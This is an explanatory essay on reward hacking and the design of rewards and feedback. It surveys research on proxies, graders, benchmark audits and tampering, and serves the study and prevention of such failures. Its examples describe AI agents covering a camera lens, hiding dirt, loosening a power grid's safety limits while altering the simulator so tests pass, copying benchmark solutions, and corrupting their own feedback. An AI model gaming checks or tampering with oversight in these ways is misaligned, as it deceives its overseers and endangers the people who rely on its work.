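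*Embedded Agency* explains the appeal of choosing at random with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, without having to trust any particular one. If they instead optimise hard for a flawed idea of a good apple, they might end up with the rotten one.

With the robot's original habits as the base distribution, the results depend on $q$.

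| Fraction $q$ | Cleans | Hides the dirt | Covers the lens | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The two tricks make up 1 percent of the robot's original behaviour, so $q$ has to be well above 0.01. The designer needs a rough idea of how common the tricks are, but she doesn't need to know what they are. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar agent, which chooses at random among states whose reward is above a threshold. They have to set the threshold in advance, and they leave open how the agent might adjust it itself.

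The designer also needs a base distribution that she can trust, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions would come from. She can trust a robot's early habits only if somebody has observed them or has other reasons to think them safe. Even then, small risks add up. At $q = 0.1$ the robot covers the lens on 1 percent of days, so if it chooses afresh every day, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred days. With its original habits the chance would be about 10 percent.

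Heavy-tailed errors are a problem here too. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts any action with a proxy reward above a threshold. An extremely high proxy reward can come from high true utility or from a large error. If the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold makes it more likely that an accepted action passed because of an error. The average true utility of the accepted actions then falls back to what it would have been without selection.

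*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of weaker optimisation because it would restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including in the many situations where the proxy is accurate, and would probably reduce performance too much. The paper is more favourable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a certain time, because this limits elaborate long-term schemes without making the agent worse at short tasks.

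### Training against the worst plausible reward

A designer who knows roughly how accurate her proxy is can use that knowledge directly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested in 2025 calling a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r$ over the behaviour of some reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

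A high correlation between the measurement and the intention offers little protection when the measurement is optimised. Under the robot's original habits, the camera's scores and the intended values have a correlation of 0.98, but a robot that maximises the camera's scores gets an intended value of 0. The correlation is high despite this because it mostly reflects the 99 percent of cases in which the robot originally either cleaned the dirt or left it.

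Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Let $\hat{R}$ be the proxy, rescaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. They prove that a policy $\pi$ improves on the reference policy by at least

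$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{R}]^2},$$

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The quantity $\chi^2$ describes how far the policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. It becomes very large when the policy often does something that the reference policy rarely did.

| The robot always | Rescaled camera score | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed improvement |
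|---|---|---|---|
| cleans | 0.98 | 1 | 0.92 |
| hides the dirt | 1.10 | 110 | −0.93 |
| covers the lens | 1.23 | 999 | −4.9 |

The robot cleans because cleaning is the only one of the three policies that is sure to be an improvement, even though it has the lowest camera score. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy in five simulated environments.

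The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes produces. If the original robot had never covered the lens, the correlation would place no limit on how bad covering it might be, and the proof would exclude any policy that covers it. Similarly, if the robot had never mopped, there would be no guarantee that mopping is worthwhile, even if the owner would have liked it.

The designer must also know $r$, which she can't calculate from the proxy alone. Suppose the owner estimates it by letting the untrained robot work for 50 days and inspecting the whole room every evening. There is about a 60 percent chance that it tries neither trick in that time. If so, every score she has seen will match the intended value exactly, and she will estimate $r$ to be 1. At $r = 1$ the second term of the formula disappears, and the robot covers the lens.

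## How far a better specification can go

The cleaning robot's owner can correct her camera's scores. If the robot covers the lens, she can add a lens detector and give a covered lens a score of 0. The robot then hides the dirt under the rug, which raises the intended value from 0 to 0.2. If she also puts a sensor under the rug and gives hidden dirt a score of 0, the robot cleans, and the intended value rises to 0.9.

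Two patches are enough here because the table contains only two tricks. How far she can get in a real house depends on whether a reward can express what she wants, how much of it her evaluation covers, how much she would have to write down, and whether she can check what she has written.

### Wishes that no reward function expresses

Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards, the standard kind of reward function, cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it. One kind of task in their proof is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the set if every acceptable policy yields the highest possible total reward and every other policy yields less.

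Suppose a robot patrols two corridors in turn and keeps to the left or the right in each. The owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both, so that people know where to expect it. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards in the second. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).$$

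The left side is the total reward the two acceptable policies earn, and the right side is the total the two unacceptable ones earn. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal. So no choice of the four rewards expresses this simple wish.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. The owner can permit both sides in both corridors, but she can't make the sides she permits in one depend on which side the robot took in the other. She also can't make random behaviour the only optimal policy. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal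 too.

Sometimes a reward can express a task only by removing some of the freedom the task allows. Suppose the owner lets the robot skip vacuuming either of two corridors, but not both. If vacuuming both, only the first, or only the second all earn the same total reward, then skipping both earns that total as well. She can make skipping both the worst option by rewarding each corridor vacuumed, but then a robot that maximises the reward will never skip either.

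According to the original theorem, some environments have tasks that rewards cannot express. Abel and Ho later restated it too strongly, as if every finite environment had such a task. With one state and two actions, there are three possible sets of acceptable policies, and a reward can express each of them. Abel and colleagues also supplied efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report if none does.

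The corridor problem is easy to solve. If the robot's description of its situation includes the side it used last, the owner can reward it for using that side again. She could also use two reward numbers and require that neither total be negative. The first number would be +1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the second number would reverse these values. Only the two acceptable policies meet this requirement. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several numbers, which can express strictly more than a single number can.

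### When rewards are enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The first four of their five conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that she is indifferent.
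- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, but nobody may be able to compute it without a complete memory of that history. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for this memory. If the same experience $t$ comes before either of two histories, the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. All five conditions hold if and only if some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give every history $h$ a utility $u$ with

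$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The patrolling robot's owner violates the fifth condition, because her preference between left and right in the second corridor depends on what happened in the first.

Ordinary safety rules can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the average risk is no higher than 2. Plan A gives 10 trips a day at a risk of 1, and plan B gives 12 trips at a risk of 3, so the company prefers A. Now suppose it tosses a coin to choose between one of these plans and plan C, which gives 5 trips at no risk. Mixing B with C gives 8.5 trips on average at a risk of 1.5, which is allowed, while mixing A with C gives only 7.5 trips, so the company now prefers the mixture with B.

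Completeness can also fail. Bowling and colleagues point to values such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare. Berlin's view of values raises the same difficulty for assistance games.

The theorem also covers a designer who sets a goal for a separate agent, but in that case it defines her preferences over histories of what she observes. The cleaning robot's owner, however, cares about dirt she may never see. Her intended values already form a reward function, but she lacks a way to observe the room that would let her calculate them.

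### Qualities that the evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model what happens to the qualities that an evaluation doesn't measure. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers with several duties shift their effort towards those that are easiest to measure. Their five axioms are:

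1. The quality of the agent's work has $N$ dimensions, and $N$ is at least 2.
2. The evaluation reduces these to a smaller number of dimensions, $K$.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. An agent with $T$ tools has at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters.

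The proofs also need an assumption that isn't on this list: the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. If the designer gives quality $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it $r_i$, the agent's weight is

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation instead of the designer's wishes. Each quality improves with effort, but with diminishing returns.

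Wang and Huang use the first four axioms and these weights to prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would like, and puts in less if every quality gets some effort. For example, suppose the cleaning robot has 100 minutes to divide between the visible floor and the floor under the rug. The owner values the two equally, each at the square root of the minutes the robot spends on it. The camera measures only the visible floor, with a weight of 1.

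| $\lambda$ | Minutes on the visible floor | Minutes under the rug | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the omitted quality doesn't fall all the way to its minimum, because the robot still shares some of the owner's wishes.

Wang and Huang thought no alignment researcher could deny their axioms, but the second one doesn't support the conclusion they draw from it. An inspector who reported only the sum of the two qualities would reduce two dimensions to one, as the axiom requires, yet a robot that maximised this sum would still spend 50 minutes on each floor. The harm comes from the formula for the weights, which assumes that an evaluation includes some qualities and leaves out the rest.

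A single overall score lets qualities vary in any way that leaves the score unchanged. If the score equals the designer's true value, small variations of this kind make no difference to her. The objection is stronger in practice, because an inspector can add up only the qualities he can assess.

The third axiom is also weaker than the proof requires. An agent can respond to an evaluation without behaving as if it maximised a weighted sum, for example, if it has learned a set of habits. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by checking whether an agent's choices stay consistent as its budget changes.

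They use the fifth axiom to argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Suppose that a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and that the designers can afford to evaluate two dimensions for each tool. With 10 tools, they can evaluate all 19 dimensions. With 100 tools they can evaluate 18 percent of them, and with 1,000 tools about 2 percent. But the fraction of pairs that interact, $\alpha$, may not stay constant as tools are added. If each tool interacted with only four others, there would be three dimensions per tool however many tools there were, and the designers could always evaluate two thirds of them.

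Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They then conclude that distortion grows as well, but this doesn't follow from their earlier result and can be false. If the floor under the rug is replaced with 100 unmeasured qualities, each as important as the visible floor, coverage for the robot with $\lambda = 0.5$ falls from a half to about 1 percent. But the owner's loss, compared with the best use of the robot's time, also falls, from 0.73 to 0.48, because the robot diverts only a little effort from each unmeasured quality to the measured one.

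In the model, the ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's weight is also a warning sign that designers can calculate before releasing a system. If human raters reward pleasing answers too much and accurate ones too little, for example, this ratio predicts flattery. A measured quality can get too little effort even when $r_i$ is above $w_i$, which contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that this is exactly when it gets too much. Suppose the owner values three qualities equally, and the evaluation gives them 2, 10 and 0 times their proper weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same square-root rule, the first quality gets 7 percent of the effort instead of a third.

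Wang and Huang make two further conjectures. The first is that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that in a range above that level, a more capable agent may leave its designer worse off. The argument assumes that an evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, and they have only partly analysed when the change would occur.

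### How many bits a safe objective needs

One can measure how much a designer has to communicate instead of counting qualities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, takes this approach. The designer sends the agent a message of $k$ bits about her true reward $r^*$, which the agent uses to build its proxy $\hat{r}$. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

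The message has to satisfy

$$k \ge I(r^*; \hat{r}),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. The message is the only connection between the two, so a thousand yes-or-no answers can't give the proxy more than a thousand bits of information about what the designer wants.

The paper defines catastrophe with two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best average result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar{V}$, is the best average result of expertly maximising a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot maximising such a function might rearrange the whole world to suit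 an arbitrary goal.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$. Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformed goal. The theorem states that if the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\big).$$

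The function $d(p \,\|\, q)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. For the outcome that is easiest to bring about, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average chance, over possible environments, that an agent who knew its environment could bring it about.

The divergence is related to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer needs to list many safe outcomes, because she doesn't know in advance which ones the environment will allow. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a billion, she needs to list about a billion of them.

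If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the designer has to send at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. That is far more than anyone could write by hand, but much less than the text that language models learn from. Text that reveals what people want would count as part of the message.

The paper's estimate for a coding agent is much larger. An outcome there is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each record is. If one outcome in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough. Safe outcomes may be far rarer than that among such long records, but the paper gives no estimate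 of how rare.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one broken vase is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups whose members share the same true reward. It replaces the chance of reaching an outcome with the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments.

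Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each possible in one environment in a thousand. If they are all possible in the same environments, the multiplier $1/p_{\text{att}}$ stays at 1,000. If each is possible independently of the others, at least one is possible in 63 percent of environments, and the multiplier falls to 1.6. An agent that generalises well might therefore need a far shorter message.

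Both theorems assume that what the designer wants is independent of which outcomes the environment allows. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example that fits this assumption poorly: people want oxygen because they evolved on Earth, which has oxygen. Past human activity has also left the world in a state that reflects what people want.

That paper replaces both baselines. The upper one becomes the value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, called orthogonal value, is the value of a simple sequence of states that is unrelated to what people want, such as a random arrangement of the world at each moment. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the upper baseline towards the lower one. If a robot knocks over a vase, the result is only slightly below the upper baseline.

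Under this definition, covering the lens is harmful but not catastrophic. Suppose the owner gets 0.1 without a robot and would get −99.9 if her house were scrambled at random. Covering the lens gives her 0, which is a thousandth of the way from 0.1 to −99.9. The new definition describes catastrophe better because it measures how much an agent undoes of what people have built. But the bound on bits uses the old baselines, so it would need a new proof.

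*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves that, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation together give a better average result than $V_0$, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding that proxy or that strength. The bound itself applies only to agents that fully optimise a fixed objective about outcomes, so it doesn't cover an agent trained to imitate people's actions, or one whose designer keeps correcting the objective.

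### Checking the tests

Code should be one of the easier things to specify, because a program can run it and check the result. OpenAI has published audits of two benchmarks that give a model a real programming problem and then run hidden tests on its answer. Developers use these benchmarks to measure models, but a reward that used the same tests would have the same faults.

The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was itself a corrected version of an earlier one. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the earlier set, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

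In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests rejected correct code because it differed in an unimportant detail. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of programs, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

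Some models passed such tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought included details from the software's release notes, such as a setting that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. The score therefore depended partly on what a model had seen in training.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4 percent). Engineers who reviewed the tasks separately found 249 broken (34.1 percent). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who audited the whole set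 reports that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3 percent, it must pass broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. Some of these probably have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

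The first audit examined only problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accept bad code, because the model appears to solve those problems. Somebody who repairs a reward by investigating low scores will miss loopholes for the same reason.

The second audit is also some evidence against Wang and Huang's assumption that evaluation never improves with greater capability. OpenAI reports that better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find, because they can inspect code, tests and past attempts much more thoroughly. Engineers confirmed most of what the agents found, and "not broken" was not their most common answer for any flagged task.

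### Rubrics and constitutions

When no program can check the work, designers can describe what they want in ordinary language, either as a rubric (a list of criteria, each with its own score) or as a constitution (a set of general principles). A grader, often another language model, compares the work with this description, and its verdicts can serve as rewards.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner writes a rubric with three equally weighted items: the visible floor is clean, there is no dirt under the rug, and nothing covers the lens. These are exactly the things she cares about. But the grader has only the photographs, and it passes an item unless a photograph shows a problem.

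| Action | Score from photographs | Score if the grader can inspect the room |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dirt | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Clean the room | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the dirt under a rug | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room | 1 | 0.33 |

A grader who sees only photographs can't use the rubric to tell cleaning from either trick. The rubric works once the grader can inspect the room, so it helps only as far as the grader has evidence about each item.

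A constitution can cover more situations than a list, because a grader can apply "do what the owner would want" to ones nobody foresaw. The grader draws on knowledge of people from its own training, so a few pages of principles can convey far more information than their length suggests. This is the strongest reply to the argument about bits. But the reward is then the grader's verdict, and an optimiser searches for whatever the grader approves of.

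Rewriting instructions can go wrong, as in the system Wahi described, where the rewritten instructions won a judge's approval by copying its preferred vocabulary. Written rules can also fail when the model receives them only as instructions, as METR found when it added "Do not cheat" to its prompt. Neither result shows that training on a constitution fails, since neither involved training a model.

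Wang and Huang describe a practice that combines written rules with patching. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, has documented how his team records each failure by an agent in a file of instructions. Anthropic periodically uses these corrections in training. In Wang and Huang's terms, this lowers $\lambda$ for the qualities the corrections cover, though each new tool may add qualities that nobody has written about yet.

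### Where patching works

Many useful tasks are narrow enough to specify almost completely. The sorting function can hardly pass tests on a thousand hidden lists without sorting, and a mathematical proof of correctness would rule out any other behaviour. Wang and Huang accept that their result doesn't apply when an evaluation covers every quality. They give formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, as a possible example.

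*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that, even for broad tasks, a designer can usually patch a particular failure once someone has identified it. No single bad outcome is inevitable, and most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless. A developer who notices that a coding agent recognises its test lists can change the lists and retrain it.

Correcting a specification depends on somebody noticing the failure in time. In the paper's example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company sees fewer outages and passed tests, so it may not learn what is wrong until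 there is a large blackout.

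## What the design of feedback can add

The electricity company could send an engineer to read the safety limits on its equipment. She would see that the agent had loosened them, even if there had been few outages. The company couldn't learn this from the outage count or the simulated tests, because the agent had already influenced both.

The cleaning robot's owner can do something similar by lifting the rug. If training then uses what she finds, the robot gets information that is missing from its camera scores. But her report is also a measurement, and a robot trained on it may learn to influence it. How much she gains depends on what the report is about and whether the robot can affect the report.

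### Reports from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If covering the lens produces a score of 1.0, the robot receives that score whenever the lens is covered, and the rewards it receives at other times give no evidence that the score is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues define decoupled feedback, which removes this restriction. While the agent is in state $s$, it receives a report $\hat{R}_s(s')$ on the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The report is blank if $s'$ can't be observed from $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

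Suppose a robot looks after two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and knows that the reports it receives are false in at most one room.

| Kind of feedback | Reports received in room 1 | Reports received in room 2 | Possible true values of the two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

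With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that the reports were false in both rooms, which the robot has ruled out. If the two sets of reports had disagreed, the robot would have needed a third room to decide between them.

The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ states produce false reports. An agent can then learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case it takes the majority report, which must be true because at most $q$ reports are false. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero in the long run.

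This is a large improvement on the earlier example of ten states with two false displays, where both Bayesian agents could lose 0.9 at every step. If each of the ten states gave the agent a report on every state, at least eight of the ten reports on any state would be right, and the agent would find the state worth 1.0.

Learning this could take a very long time. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received all the feedback it needs. With ten states, two actions and an average of five steps between the most distant states, the proof guarantees only that this takes at most about 20 million steps on average.

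Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several sources of information. Stories can describe almost any situation and an agent can hear them almost anywhere, so it could collect many reports on each state. Designers could also bring the agent back to a secure laboratory, where people carefully evaluate situations it has met elsewhere. Assistance games meet the condition less well, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of states she could soon reach. If a robot misperceives her actions in one room and always concludes that she wants to stay there, it may have no evidence from other rooms to correct the mistake.

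The key assumption is that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This fits a faulty sensor, but not an owner who never thinks of looking under rugs, because she would rate a room with hidden dirt too highly wherever the robot asked her. Five reports based on the same photographs would all be wrong, so a majority vote would not help. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken evaluations of this kind need different assumptions.

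The theorem also treats the false reports as fixed. An agent that maximised the majority verdict, instead of using it as evidence, would have a reason to corrupt more than $q$ sources, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

The video game CoinRun can produce the same ambiguity as the earlier example of the star at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 1 for collecting a coin and nothing for anything else. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "go right" and "get the coin" fit the rewards equally well.

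Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. More precisely, its behaviour in training is near-optimal for both the true reward $R$ and some other reward $R'$, but in the new environment it is near-optimal only for $R'$.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They also tested a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right. The agent collected only slightly more coins than this program, and its small advantage probably came from having learned to avoid obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

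Their own method, ACE, let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. It compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one that represented success. The agent trained on the chosen reward function for another 100,000 steps.

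| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE without the question, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE with one answer from a person | 71.70% |

About half of the gain over standard training came before anybody answered the question. Some of that early gain may be due to practice, because the ACE agents learned on levels of the new kind and the standard agent didn't. The answer added another 6 percentage points. The company Aligned AI owns the algorithm and took part in testing it, and the published description leaves out how the algorithm arrives at its candidates.

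One answer was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. If the candidates had been "go right" and "go up", the agent could not have learned about the coin from the person's choice. The method therefore relies on the outside assumption that the list contains the intended goal and that the person can recognise it from a picture. Recognising the goal would be harder with a cleaning robot, since a clean room and a room with dirt under the rug may look the same in a picture.

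After the question, the agent optimises the chosen reward function like any other. That function is a program's estimate of what counts as getting a coin, so the agent might find an image that satisfies it when there is no coin. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but the test lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training.

### Choosing what to ask

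A designer with many candidates needs a way to choose her questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from a problem that ordinary inverse reward design leaves unsolved. Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the program picks a \$6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the \$7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. Later it buys her an overnight flight, because she never added a penalty for those.

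Inverse reward design treats her reward function as evidence that the \$7 flight was the best one available. This is true, but it doesn't show what she thinks of overnight flights, because she never had to compare the worse options. Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a \$6 overnight flight and one that would buy an \$8 daytime flight. She chooses the second because avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than saving \$2.

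The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. If $Q$ is the question, $w$ is her answer, $D$ is what she has answered so far and $r^*$ is the true reward function, the gain is

$$H[w \mid Q, D] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[w \mid Q, r^*]\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew exactly what she wanted. If she would toss a coin to answer, both terms are 1 bit and the question is worthless.

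In the cleaning robot example, suppose the three hypotheses about the owner are equally likely and she answers reliably. The robot learns nothing by asking whether she prefers a clean floor to a dirty one, because all three hypotheses predict the same answer. Asking whether she prefers cleaning to hiding the dirt provides about 0.92 bits of information. If she prefers cleaning, the robot can conclude that she wants a clean room. If she prefers hiding the dirt, a second question about covering the lens decides between the other two hypotheses.

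In simulations with a million possible reward functions, Mindermann and colleagues found that well-chosen questions led to much less regret in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design. Even random questions with only a few options did better than the ordinary method after about five answers. The program interpreted the simulated people's answers using the same model of human choice that generated them, so these results don't show how well the method works with real people.

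In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the program assumed that each feature contributed separately, so its list of hypotheses didn't include the true reward. After asking its questions, this version was confident about the reward function but still performed badly. Good questions can therefore make an agent certain of the best hypothesis on its list even when every hypothesis there is wrong. The method also can't learn the value of something that never appears in the training environment, such as the lava in the earlier example.

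If training rewarded the agent for the owner's answers instead of letting it use them as evidence, the agent would have a reason to ask whichever questions made her sound pleased.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

When a person judges an action after the agent has taken it, the action may already have influenced their judgement. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the person judges. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses the approval only to adjust the probability of the judged action.

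Suppose the robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. The owner's honest approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing the button.

| What the robot does | Feedback if it asked about cleaning | Feedback if it asked about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary robot gets feedback only on what it has done, so it sees only the 1 in the top row and the 10 in the bottom row, and it learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, all four cases occur. Whatever the robot does, asking about cleaning returns 1 more than asking about pressing, so it learns to clean.

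The proof works in the same way. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The term with $c$ disappears because $c$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$, and because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero.

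This requires tampering to change the feedback on every question by the same amount. A photograph that turned all feedback into 1.0 would not meet this requirement, but it would do limited harm. It would favour neither action, though the robot would learn nothing more while the photograph stayed in place. Tampering that favoured particular questions would be worse. If pressing the button made the owner approve only of button-pressing, the feedback in the bottom row might be 1 and 10, and the robot could learn to press the button after all.

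Uesato and colleagues tested the method with two standard training algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients, in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
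| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

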